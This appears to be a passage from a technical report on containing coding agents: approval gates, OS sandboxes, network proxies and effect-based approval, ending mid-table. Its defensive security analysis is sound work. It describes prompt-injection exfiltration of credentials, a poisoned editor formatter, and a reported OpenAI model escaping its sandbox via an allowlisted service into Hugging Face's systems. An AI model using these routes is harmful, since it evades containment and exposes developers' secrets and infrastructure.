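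How often the developer must review changes depends on when the agent tests. If it makes all its edits first and tests once, the developer reads the changes once, which careful developers do before a commit anyway. But agents commonly edit and test in a loop. With 15.9 test runs per task and edits between them, the developer would review changes about sixteen times for one bug. The median Claude Code turn in Baumann and colleagues' data lasts about 20 seconds, so one review could easily take longer than the work it interrupts.

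Review is practical for a final test run or a deployment script that rarely changes, but much less practical for the repeated runs an agent uses to find its own mistakes.

### Agents that only read

Agents that only read files avoid this problem, which arises only when an agent can both edit files and run code. An allowlist like ShellPlan's can support a read-only agent for a whole session. None of the allowed commands can change what is trusted under A1, so the guarantee is as good for the last command as for the first, provided the agent's other tools can't change it either.

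Reading code without changing it is a substantial use of coding agents. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the most common specific request was to understand existing code, at 18.2% of prompts. The agent wrote none of the committed code in 25% of sessions, but that figure overstates the share of reading-only sessions, because the agent also helped with debugging and Git operations in them, which can require more than reading.

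An agent that edits files but never runs anything is a middle case. It can't use the tests to reach the rest of the machine unless a hook or background program runs the edited files. The developer runs the tests and passes the errors back, roughly as people did with chat assistants before agents could run commands.

### Isolating only the commands that run code

Defenders of allowlists can also accept that the argument holds for tests and builds but limit its consequences. The gate would normally run inspection commands that have a specification and put everything else in a sandbox, so it would not have to recognise every command that executes project code.

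The combination fits Li's theorem, which already assumes that an adversary controls every file in the workspace. A test run that can write only to the workspace cannot change anything the theorem relies on, so the guarantee still holds for later inspection commands. The sandbox also has to stop every process the tests started, because the theorem does not cover an outside process that changes files while a command runs. The order of the two decisions also matters. In Codex CLI, a matching allow rule switched the sandbox off, so a developer who added pytest to the allowlist to avoid prompts would have removed the isolation from the command that most needed it.

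This arrangement keeps the speed and simplicity of an allowlist for inspection commands, but the commands it isolates are the ones most likely to need the network or write files. When Monperrus later tried to replay program runs from his Claude Code sessions, he had to exclude 16,074 of about 38,900 (41%) because they needed the network. He replayed 400 of the remaining runs in a sandbox with no network and a file system that was read-only except for disposable temporary and cache directories, and the sandbox blocked 130. The runs include many programs besides tests, and his sandbox was stricter than a coding agent needs, since an agent's tests can normally write to the workspace.

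He also tried eight test suites from repositories written entirely by agents, with build and cache directories writable. Five passed, and one skipped all its tests because they modify a live mail account. Two could not run. One writes to the repository, which a sandbox with a writable workspace would allow. The other uses a build tool that could not start offline, so the developer would have to open some network access or supply what the tool needs another way.

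## What operating-system isolation can guarantee

On an ordinary machine, the kernel has to stop a running test suite from writing outside the workspace. It can enforce only the limits that the agent's harness, the software around the model, sets before the command starts. A sandbox's protection therefore depends on which limits the harness chooses and which processes it exempts.

### One test run inside a sandbox

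Suppose Codex proposes `npm test` in a project where an attacker has planted a test. The test reads an access key from the developer's home directory, tries to send it to a server, and tries to add a line to the script that runs in every new terminal.

1. The harness turns the developer's settings into a profile, which OpenAI's *Permissions* describes as a named policy with rules for files and rules for network destinations.
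2. The harness asks the operating system to start the shell with those limits attached.
3. The shell starts npm, which starts a second shell and the test runner. Each new process inherits the limits.
4. The planted test asks the kernel to open the terminal's start-up script for writing. The kernel returns an error, and the file stays as it was.
5. The test tries to connect to the attacker's server. This fails too, because the default profile allows no network access.
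6. The other tests run normally, and the harness passes their output to the model.

The test reads the key, because Codex's default profile allows broad reads, and it could print the key into the output the model receives. But the test itself can't upload the key. The kernel never uses the command string, so it would have refused the same two requests if the planted code had run under `make` or in a Python script.

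### How each operating system applies the limits

On Linux, both Codex and Claude Code use bubblewrap, a tool that runs a program in its own namespaces. A namespace gives a process a private view of part of the system, such as its files or network. In that view, system directories can be read-only while the workspace stays writable. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI codex sandbox Subcommand* that Codex also uses Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts a process's access to files, on kernels that support it. About seven months earlier, Willison (2025) found in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp, a kernel filter on system calls, to block the network.

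On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into the operating system. The harness generates a policy file for each profile, which makes the limits easy to change.

Isolation was harder to build on Windows. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows had nothing suited to a coding agent when he joined the Codex team in September 2025. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits programs whose access needs are known in advance, but Codex runs shells, build tools and whatever else a task requires. Wiesen instead created a separate security identity for the sandbox and gave it write access to the workspace. A sandboxed command can change a file only if both the user and at least one identity on a short list, which includes the sandbox's own, have permission to do so.

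Wiesen's first version tried to limit network access without administrator rights. It set environment variables that pointed network tools at a dead address, and it placed stand-ins for remote-login programs ahead of the real ones on the search path. This stopped a lot of normal traffic, but he calls it "advisory" because a program could ignore the variables and open a connection itself, as some well-behaved programs with their own networking code would have done. The current version, which requires administrator rights to install, runs commands as one of two dedicated Windows users, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections for one of them.

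### The network proxy

Many useful commands need to connect to one or two hosts, such as a package registry. Claude Code routes these connections through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards them. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands on Linux run in a network namespace with no connection to the developer's network, and on macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.

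Claude Code uses environment variables to direct tools to the proxy, much as Wiesen's first version used them to block traffic. But a program that ignores the variables in Claude Code still can't reach the network, because the proxy is the only route out. This also affects legitimate tools such as plain `ssh` and most database drivers, which ignore the proxy variables and so can't connect even to a host that the developer has allowed.

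The proxy checks each requested hostname against a list that starts empty. When a command needs a host that isn't on the list, the command waits while the developer decides. In auto mode, the model submits the hosts with the command, and the classifier reviews both. If the classifier approves, those hosts are open to that command only. The proxy also refuses an allowed hostname if it resolves only to local addresses, including the address where cloud machines fetch their own credentials.

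By default, the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it can check the hostname a program supplies but not the data the program sends. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that a program may be able to use an allowed hostname to reach an unlisted host, and that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let a program send data out.

An experimental setting makes the proxy decrypt traffic, which also lets it protect credentials. The sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the real key, and the proxy inserts the key only into requests to approved hosts. A test that tried to print the key would print the placeholder.

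### What the guarantee says

Let *P* be the set of accesses that a profile permits. Operating-system isolation can guarantee that, for every command string *s* and every state σ, no process inside the boundary performs an access outside *P*.

The sandbox blocks any access that its profile forbids, even when the approval gate allows the command. If the profile forbids every effect that the policy Π prohibits, a gate that allows every string is therefore sound. This does not contradict the two-Makefile proof, which used the effects of a command running without a sandbox, because the sandbox changes those effects.

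Codex keeps the `.git` directory read-only by default. If the agent runs `make clean && make` in workspace A, the kernel stops the recipe from deleting the Git history but lets it delete the source files. The developer can restore the last committed version but loses any later edits. The same limits apply in both workspaces, so nobody has to check which one the command is running in. In workspace B, the command works as intended, provided the build needs no access beyond what the profile allows.

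Claude Code's documented defaults would give a different result in workspace A because they protect Git's hooks and configuration but leave most of `.git` writable. The recipe could therefore destroy the local history as well. The guarantee holds in both products, but neither default profile forbids deleting source files.

Undecidability doesn't weaken the guarantee either, because the kernel decides about a request when a process makes it and never has to predict one.

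Li's proof for ShellPlan assumed that about twenty utilities behave as specified. A sandbox needs no such assumption about the programs inside it, which is why it can cover a test suite. It makes these assumptions instead:

- **The kernel and the proxy enforce the profile correctly.** The kernel contains far more code than Li's twenty utilities, so it offers more places for an error. But developers already depend on it to keep users and programs apart, and a great many people look for its flaws.
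- **The profile forbids everything that the policy prohibits.** A gap in the profile is a gap in the protection, even if the kernel works perfectly.
- **Nothing outside the boundary acts for a process inside it.** On Linux, for example, a program can often ask another program on the same machine to do something through a Unix socket, a local communication channel. Anthropic notes that access to Docker's socket in effect gives a command access to the whole machine. An optional seccomp filter in Claude Code's sandbox blocks such sockets.

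### Default profiles and the reasons for them

GitLab, a platform for hosting and building code, runs some agent tasks, which it calls flows, on remote machines. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a design that uses the same open-source sandbox package as Claude Code. The three products have similar defaults.

| | Codex | Claude Code, with the sandbox on | GitLab remote flows |
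| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes allowed | Workspace | Working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds | Current directory and `/tmp` |
| Writes denied | `.git` and `.codex`, among others | Agent settings, shell start-up files, editor settings, Git hooks and configuration | The sandbox's own settings |
| Reads | Almost anything the user can read | The whole computer, except denied directories | Everything except SSH keys |
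| Network | None | No host until someone approves it | The local machine and GitLab's own services |

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the sandbox's rules. Codex can write in the workspace so that it doesn't need permission for every edit. It can't write to `.git` or `.codex` because a command could otherwise plant a Git hook or loosen Codex's own settings. It can read many files outside the repository because compilers and build tools need libraries and configuration from there. This means it may also be able to read files containing keys.

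Blocking the network partly offsets the risk of broad read access, because a command that reads a key can't upload it. A developer who later allows access to one host for a download therefore weakens the protection of every readable file. Anthropic says that without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and that without file isolation, it could tamper with system files to gain network access.

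GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* gives a more modest reason for the change, saying that it is low-risk and fits how language models naturally behave.

A complete list of protected files is hard to write. In June 2026, Claude Code's documentation listed little beyond its settings files and, in some setups, Git's hooks and configuration. By October, Anthropic listed four groups of protected paths, including files that would make Git treat the working directory as a bare repository. On Linux, the sandbox deletes several of those files if they appear while a command is running. Some of the additions may only reflect fuller documentation, but the bare-repository entries address the danger that makes even `git status` hard to approve from its text. The list also covers files that a program outside the sandbox would run later, and no fixed list can name every such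 file in every project.

### What stays outside the boundary

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in file and web tools run outside it and follow the permission rules instead, so the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the web tools. If a developer denies sandboxed commands access to a credentials file, `cat` can't open that file, but the agent's Read tool still can unless a separate permission rule forbids it.

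Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. MCP servers are programs that give an agent more tools through a shared protocol. To isolate everything together, Anthropic advises running Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox package.

NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* points out that controls enforced by the agent may cover its own tools but not arbitrary shell commands. Claude Code's sandbox does cover those commands, but it doesn't cover the agent's own tools, so a developer needs both permission rules and sandboxing.

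Many installations have no sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and on native Windows commands run unsandboxed, though a Windows user can run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. On Linux, the developer may have to install bubblewrap, and the default security policy of Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the developer or an administrator has changed a setting.

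GitLab made the same choice. If a flow's machine lacks the sandbox package or the necessary privileges, the flow runs unprotected, with a warning in the job log and access to any network destination the machine can reach. An administrator can require the sandbox, so that the job fails instead. But the requirement checks for a command named `srt`, and a project that supplies its own system image or setup script controls which program has that name. GitLab acknowledges that the requirement can't guarantee isolation for such projects. The check has the same weakness as a text-only approver, because it relies on a name that the project can assign to any program.

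In an experiment on restricted agents, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues tested every limit before each run, including by trying to bypass it through nested shells and child processes. If any test failed, they discarded the machine and started again. A product could run similar checks when a session begins.

Developers can also exclude particular commands from the sandbox. Claude Code keeps a list of these for tools that don't work inside it, and matches the text of each call against the list. Anthropic warns that if an excluded command acts on a file in the workspace, the agent can write that file and then run it outside the sandbox. Every such entry brings back the problem of letting an agent both edit and test code.

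When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, Claude asks the developer before retrying, unless an existing allow rule matches the command. This is milder than the defect Li found in Codex CLI because it applies only after a failure, and Anthropic documents it. A developer who adds an allow rule to avoid prompts may not realise that the rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox. A strict mode turns off the retry, but excluded commands still run outside the sandbox.

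### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own file tree and network but shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine runs a separate kernel on simulated hardware. Either can enclose the whole agent, including its file tools and hooks, and hide the rest of the developer's files. A Docker sandbox, for example, shows only the current project's working tree by default, according to the University of Cambridge's guidance for its developers. Shah (2026), in *What Is an Agent Execution Sandbox?*, a guide from a vendor of coding tools, recommends stronger isolation than a standard container for production use, because one flaw in the shared kernel can expose the host. Process sandboxes also share the kernel, but they let commands run in the developer's existing environment, with its tools and settings, which OpenAI says can take work to reproduce in a container. Wiesen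 rejected a disposable Windows virtual machine for a similar reason, and because Windows Home doesn't include it. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, describes prototypes of an intermediate design for the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. It runs each of the agent's commands in a separate Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and hosts the developer allows.

### What isolation costs and saves

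The main convenience of a sandbox is that it reduces approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most commands that run inside the sandbox need no prompt, including `npm test` and scripts the agent has just written. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure comes from the company's own staff using its own product, and it predates auto mode, which removes many prompts by other means. For developers who already use auto mode, a sandbox probably removes fewer prompts, and its main benefit is limiting what an approved command can do.

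Sandboxing adds little time. Unsloth, which makes software for training and running models, found that it added 50 milliseconds per call on Linux, 110 on macOS and 164 on Windows in its own product. That is much longer than the delay from ShellPlan's check, which is about a millisecond per task, but a person would hardly notice it.

A larger drawback of isolation is that it can block work. A strict sandbox stopped many of the programs that Monperrus replayed. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how such limits affect agents that have to finish a task. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with three attempts per task at each of three levels of restriction.

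At the open level, the agents had administrator rights, a writable file system and full internet access. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level also made the file system read-only outside a small set of directories and sent all traffic through a proxy that allowed 205 domains. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they found out only when operations failed.

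Every combination succeeded less often and cost more to run at the strictest level than at the open one. Success fell least for Grok 4.5, by 7.1 percentage points, and most for Claude Sonnet 5, by 18.3. Cost rose least for GPT-5.6 Luna, by 16%, and most for Grok 4.5, by 167%.

Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks require something that the strictest policy forbids. Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that the other 82 have a permitted solution.

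| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks, % of runs | Open | No administrator rights | Strictest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

Most of the drop came from removing administrator rights, which a coding agent on a developer's laptop usually doesn't have. For such an agent, the better comparison is between the second and third columns, which show a further drop of 1.8 points from the file and network limits. The paper reports only three attempts per task and advises against reading much into small differences. The test also favors the sandbox in one respect, because it allowed 205 domains and Codex allows none by default.

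Agents ran into network limits most often. At the strictest level, 500 of 2,051 attempts included a blocked connection, 283 included a refused privilege, and 158 included a refused file operation. Agents rarely gave up. On two tasks studied with 100 runs per condition, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled, almost always because the agent built a blocked tool from source or found substitute data.

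Agents in ordinary use can avoid some of this. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex falls back to asking for approval when its sandbox blocks something a task needs. Claude Code includes the name of a blocked host in the command's result, so the model can identify what failed. Davidovich and colleagues' agents got only the raw error and had nobody to ask. Each approval request adds a prompt, which offsets some of the reduction in prompts.

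The losses were also uneven across tasks. On the 50 of 82 tasks where the benchmark's own reference solution worked unchanged at the strictest level, agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32, which needed a new solution that complied with the policy, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A bug fix in a project whose dependencies are already installed probably resembles the first group, while setting up a new project, which involves downloads and system packages, resembles the second.

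## What isolation still leaves to judgement

A gate that allows every command is sound if the sandbox's profile forbids every effect that the policy Π prohibits. That condition is hard to meet because a profile can refer only to what the kernel or the proxy can check when a process makes a request, such as the file path, the kind of operation or the host, and whether the developer wants the effect often depends on other facts.

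The two-Makefile argument therefore applies to profiles as well. Suppose a command tries to delete a file in the workspace. In one session the file is left over from a build, and in another it is the only copy of a morning's work. The request is identical in both sessions, so a profile must either allow both deletions or block both. Other kinds of harm can also begin with a request that an ordinary profile permits.

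| What the command does | Request the profile permits | What makes it harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes uncommitted work | Deleting a file in the workspace | No other copy exists |
| Alters a tool that the developer's editor uses | Writing a file in the workspace | A program outside the sandbox will run the file |
| Reads an access key | Reading a file outside the workspace | The contents are secret |
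| Takes over a package service | Connecting to an allowed host | The host can connect to many others |
| Deletes a branch on a server | Connecting to an allowed host | The server accepts the developer's credentials |

### Work that exists only in the workspace

Suppose a developer has spent an afternoon on a folder of test data that Git does not track yet. The agent mistakes it for build output and deletes it. Codex makes the `.git` directory read-only, but that doesn't help because Git has no copy of the folder.

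A narrower profile could prevent this. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, which can be given access to a user's folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last mode would have saved the test data. It suits documents better than code, though, because builds constantly delete and replace files. It also lets a program empty a file by overwriting it. For code, a developer could allow writes only to the directories the task needs to change, which protects everything else whatever the command does.

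To protect files that the agent has to change, the harness can copy the workspace to a place that sandboxed commands can't write to before each command runs. The developer can then undo a mistaken deletion, but only after noticing that something is missing. This method is sound for the weaker policy "never destroy the only copy", and it resembles Pérez-Acle's example of a rule that a machine can confirm, which required a backup before the first write.

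### Files that run later, outside the sandbox

OpenAI describes an attack that its own sandbox does not prevent. An agent could insert malicious code into a package in the project's `node_modules` directory, such as the code formatter Prettier. If the developer's editor runs that copy of Prettier on every save, the next save executes the code outside the sandbox. The change might not appear in `git status`, because developers often configure Git to ignore `node_modules`.

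The sandbox has enforced its profile correctly here, but its guarantee covers only the processes inside the boundary, and the editor is outside. OpenAI addresses this by combining the sandbox with training that helps the model use its access as the user intended, so this case depends on the model's judgement.

A profile could write-protect `node_modules` except while the developer installs packages. That would be sound for the directory, but the agent must still edit the project's source files, which also run outside the sandbox later, when the developer starts the application or a colleague downloads it. Developers can review source changes before committing them, but few people would look for changes in a directory that Git ignores. A profile could therefore let the agent write only files that somebody will review, and trusted tools could recreate installed packages and compiled programs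 afterwards. The remaining risk would then depend on code review, which is fallible but which careful teams already do.

NVIDIA recommends putting the developer's whole editing environment in the sandbox, including the hooks and tools it starts. The altered formatter would then run under the same limits as the agent. The protection ends when the code reaches a machine without those limits. NVIDIA's guidance does not cover the risks of inaccurate or manipulated output, which NVIDIA considers the user's responsibility.

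Configuration files are easier to protect because the agent seldom needs to change them. GitLab reads the file of sandbox rules only from a project's default branch, so an agent's edit on its own branch has no effect until somebody merges it. Anthropic expects a related problem with instruction files and saved memory, which an agent reloads each time it starts. Instructions that an attacker plants there outlast the session, even though no program ever executes them.

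### Secrets that commands can read

In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

A classifier that compares an agent's actions with the user's request has little basis for blocking the theft here, because the harmful step was part of the request. Isolation with a narrow enough profile is clearly better than judgement, because limits on files or network connections would have stopped the theft whether or not the user had requested it.

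Default profiles leave most files readable, and blocking known secrets one at a time misses any secret that nobody listed. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so Anthropic tells developers to name the ones they want protected. A developer can also have Claude Code hide only the secret part of a file by giving a pattern that matches it. If the pattern matches nothing, commands on Linux can read the whole file by default.

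The opposite approach is to list what commands may read. A Claude Code setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading home directories and mounted volumes while keeping the working directories readable, and Willison's prototypes give commands access only to the folders the developer allows. Such a list is sound for any secret kept outside the allowed folders, though the developer has to find out which outside files compilers and build tools need. It does not protect secrets inside the workspace, where developers often keep files of access tokens, as NVIDIA points out.

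The most reliable protection is to keep the secret away from the command. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a session token with fewer rights, which the user can revoke separately. Thakker told Help Net Security that a short-lived credential limits how long a stolen copy remains useful, while a proxy that adds the credential to outgoing requests prevents the agent from holding a copy at all. He warned that a short-lived token offers little protection if it is stored beside a refresh token, which can obtain new ones.

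### Services that lend their own reach

A list of allowed hosts limits only which machines a command can contact directly. If the command can make an allowed service send requests on its behalf, it can reach whatever that service can reach. The isolation guarantee depends on nothing outside the boundary acting for a process inside it, and any allowed service could violate that condition.

OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that an OpenAI model under internal evaluation in July 2026 had escaped its sandbox through a package service on the allowlist and entered Hugging Face's internal systems. People who write allowlists usually consider what data could leave through each host. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), published after the disclosure, argues that they should also consider what an agent could do after taking over the service. GitLab's own sandbox always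 allows connections to the local machine, so any service that listens there deserves the same scrutiny.

GitLab recommends four measures:

- Block the parts of the service that a build never uses, such as its administration pages.
- Limit the service's own outgoing connections to the package registries it serves.
- Monitor it for unusual traffic, which should stand out because build traffic is monotonous.
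- Secure every internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the open internet.

The limit on outgoing connections is the measure closest to a guarantee. If a firewall enforces it, an agent that takes over the service can reach only the permitted package registries, so the limit holds even if the service's software has flaws. The agent could still misuse the registries, for example by uploading data to one that accepts packages from anyone.

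A service can also be dangerous even if it has no flaw. Somebody outside Anthropic reported such a problem in Cowork, whose allowlist has to include Anthropic's API because the product depends on it. An attacker placed a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's own API key in the user's shared folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist.

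Anthropic concluded that putting a host on an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant", because it permits every function the host offers. It now runs a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects traffic to Anthropic's API and forwards only requests that carry the token issued to that machine. This soundly enforces the policy "upload only to the user's own account", as long as commands can't get around the proxy.

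No such check is practical for every website. Thakker notes that a plain request to an approved host can carry data in its URL, and that approving a host means trusting the platform but not everything people write there. He would require approval before an agent that has read untrusted content sends anything out. Like the rule against network connections after reading a password file, this one is enforceable but stops harmless work, because coding agents read untrusted content in most repositories.

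### Remote actions with valid credentials

When an agent pushes code to GitHub, the kernel handles an encrypted connection to an allowed host, which looks the same whether the push adds a commit to a new branch or erases the history of the main one. Cloud commands are similar, since requests to list servers and to delete them go to the same provider. Neither limits on local files nor a backup of the workspace helps with the damage. Thakker describes agents on one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours.

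Three kinds of control could be sound here. The remote server can enforce a rule, such as refusing direct pushes to the main branch, which then holds whatever program the agent uses. The developer can give the agent a credential that permits only what the task needs. Anthropic notes that an organisation can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent's database access is read-only. The third control is a proxy that interprets the request.

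Anthropic built a proxy of this kind for Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a sandbox on a remote server. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how it handles Git:

1. The agent runs `git push` in the sandbox. The Git program there connects to the proxy and presents a credential made only for this purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential.
3. It then examines the Git request, including the destination repository and the branch. The agent may push only to the branch set for the session.
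4. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real access token and forwards the request to GitHub.

The proxy makes the same decision whether the agent typed `git push`, a test script started Git, or malicious code in a library made the connection. The effect it controls is explicit in the request, so undecidability and hidden project files don't matter. The real token never enters the sandbox, and code that steals the substitute credential can do only what the proxy already permits.

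This design still depends on the proxy reading a Git request the same way GitHub does. Differences between two readings of the same text caused many of the failures that Li found in command gates. Agreement should be easier here because a Git request has a much simpler structure than a Bash command, but the proxy is new software. Anthropic says that across its products the standard isolation tools held up and the failures were in its own additions, including the allowlist proxy in Cowork.

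The proxy also leaves the content of the push to judgement. A commit to the permitted branch may contain a bad change or a secret, and if the repository is public, the push publishes the commit. If a build server runs the code on every new branch, it will run code the agent wrote with whatever access the server has.

Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* also describes a service that adds credentials outside the sandbox, at the network layer, so the agent never has them. This prevents theft but does not by itself limit what the agent can do with the account. Thakker calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request a "confused deputy", a program that uses its authority for whoever asks. He recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the rights it needs and a list of permitted destinations.

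Each service also needs its own handling. For example, requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature computed over their contents, so Claude Code's proxy has to sign a request again after replacing a placeholder with the real key. It can't do this for some types of request, such as streaming uploads. A team can reasonably build request checks for Git and one cloud provider, but probably not for every service its developers use.

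### Requests to leave the sandbox

Any profile will sometimes block a command that the developer wants. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex may have to ask before it leaves the sandbox or uses the network, and developers can route these requests to themselves or to an automatic reviewer. In some permission modes, Claude Code asks the developer before it retries a command outside the sandbox. Auto mode instead sends the command to a classifier, another mode refuses every retry, and the mode that skips permission checks runs the command without asking.

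Suppose `npm install` fails because the sandbox blocks the network, and the agent asks to run it again without the sandbox. The project's `package.json` determines which packages npm installs, and packages can include scripts that run during installation. The agent could already have edited `package.json` inside the sandbox without a prompt. A reviewer who sees only the text `npm install` cannot tell what those scripts will do, yet approving the command lets them run with all of the developer's permissions. Text-only approval therefore still has its original problem, but only for the commands that run outside the sandbox.

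Fewer prompts help, since people review less carefully as prompts accumulate. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic estimates that auto mode's classifier misses about 17% of overeager actions, and describes it as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". When the classifier approves a request to leave the sandbox, the sandbox no longer provides a second layer.

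Anthropic traces the weakness to the program outside the sandbox that can grant exceptions. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can get that program to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no such program because the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine. After a failure of the virtual machine made the product unusable, Anthropic moved the agent's control software outside it but kept code execution inside.

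A developer can get a similar result in Claude Code by turning off the retry, but some ordinary work then fails. For example, if merging a branch requires Git to replace a file that the sandbox protects, the merge fails and the developer has to run it in another terminal. Doing this once a week is reasonable, but it is less so if the agent needs the blocked tool every few minutes.

### What an approval or a command rule is worth there

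NVIDIA's red team wants a person to approve every instance of an action that would violate the isolation controls, and says that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control". As with standing approvals of `make` or `npm test`, the state may have changed by the next run. The team would also deny access to the most sensitive files even when the user approves it, so that a mistaken click can't expose them.

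Asking for approval every time risks approval fatigue, so NVIDIA's recommendation works only if the sandbox profile covers routine needs and requests to leave the sandbox are rare. If an agent needs approval to leave twenty times a day, the team should change the profile, because the later approvals will probably provide little protection.

Products can also change what the developer approves. If a command needs one package registry, approving access to that host for that command alone is much safer than approving the command to run without limits. The proxy can enforce the narrower approval exactly, whatever the command does. Claude Code's auto mode works this way for network hosts. The reviewer still has to judge whether the agent should contact the host, but no longer has to predict every effect of the command from its text.

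OpenAI's rules for Codex can allow, prompt for or forbid commands that begin with certain words when they run outside the sandbox. Unlike a rule that allows commands, one that forbids or prompts can't widen access, so it adds some protection even if it is incomplete.

A rule that allows a command outside the sandbox is much riskier, because a mistake in the rule gives the command full access. It can be sound only under conditions like those Li set for ShellPlan, where the program is known, its arguments are limited and the configuration it reads can be trusted. A sandbox makes the last condition easier to meet, because it can stop earlier commands from changing the user's settings and Git's configuration. A narrow rule for fetching from a Git server could therefore be reasonable, but a rule for `npm` or `docker` would not be, because the agent can write the files that control what those tools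 do.

Claude Code runs a line outside the sandbox only if every command in it matches an entry on its list of excluded commands. Even then, the line stays in the sandbox if it changes directory, writes its output to a file or inserts the output of another command. This is a sensible precaution, because when a match is uncertain the developer loses some convenience but the limits stay in place. The precaution can't make a badly chosen entry safe, however. If a developer excludes Git's network commands so that they work over SSH, those commands can reach any host, not only the ones on the allowlist.

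Some actions, such as applying a change to a company's servers, need broad access whatever the rule says. Thakker would split these into two permissions, so that the agent may propose the change and produce a plan showing the change's effects, but a person applies it through the same review as a colleague's change. The reviewer can then read the plan as well as the command.

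## Approving a command by its observed effects

A reviewer can see what a server change will do by reading its plan before anyone applies it. Most shell commands have no such plan, but an approver can get similar evidence by running the command where its effects can be undone, examining what it did, and then deciding whether to keep the result. The two-Makefile proof doesn't apply to this approver, who would see the trial run delete source files in one workspace and build output in the other. Wu and colleagues, who devised that example, built such a system, CAPER, in October 2026.

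### One command through CAPER

Suppose the agent proposes to run a Python script that the repository supplies for checking the project's dependencies.

1. **Snapshot.** The agent works in a Docker container, and CAPER saves the container's current state.
2. **Traced run.** CAPER runs the command in that container with networking disabled and limits on time, memory and processes. It records the system calls of the command and its child processes, and withholds the output from the agent.
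3. **Effects report.** CAPER reduces the trace to a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, printed output and reads of credentials. For small text files it includes the changed lines. For output and connections, it names the process responsible and the files that process had read.
4. **Decision.** A language model receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
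5. **Commit or roll back.** If the model allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something safer.

In the run Wu and colleagues recorded, the script read the project's credentials file and tried to connect to three network addresses. The connections failed, and the approver blocked the command because neither action belongs in a dependency check. The report was 3.4 kilobytes, and the raw trace was 165 kilobytes.

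An approved command runs only once, because CAPER keeps the result of the trial. For changes inside the container, the approver therefore judges exactly what CAPER commits, and nothing can change between check and use. Undecidability doesn't matter either, because the approver has a record of the run and doesn't need to predict it. A fixed rule could enforce some policies exactly, such as rejecting every run that deleted a file Git does not track, whatever program deleted it. CAPER uses a language model because most policies depend on what the user asked for.

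### Two benchmarks

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in small software projects. Some projects contain planted instructions. Others offer the agent a risky shortcut, or include a warning that an otherwise reasonable request is dangerous, such as a sign that a database is in production use. Claude Opus 4.6 did best but still caused harm in 54.7% of the runs in which it was able to act. On the tasks with risky shortcuts, which involve no attacker, the average harm rate across models was 68.3%.

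Wu and colleagues used the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell. They also built YoloFS-Ext from a set of tasks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool, for example to deploy the project, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. Each dangerous task has a twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code is harmless, so blocking the tool in the twin is always a mistake.

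They compared CAPER with five approvers that decide from text: the rule checker CARE, three guardrail models (models trained to classify requests or actions as unsafe) and Claude Code's auto mode. Every system worked with the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Approver | SABER tasks harmed, % | YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed, % | Dangerous tool blocked, % | Harmless twin blocked, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
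| None | 19.7 | 71.6 | – | – |
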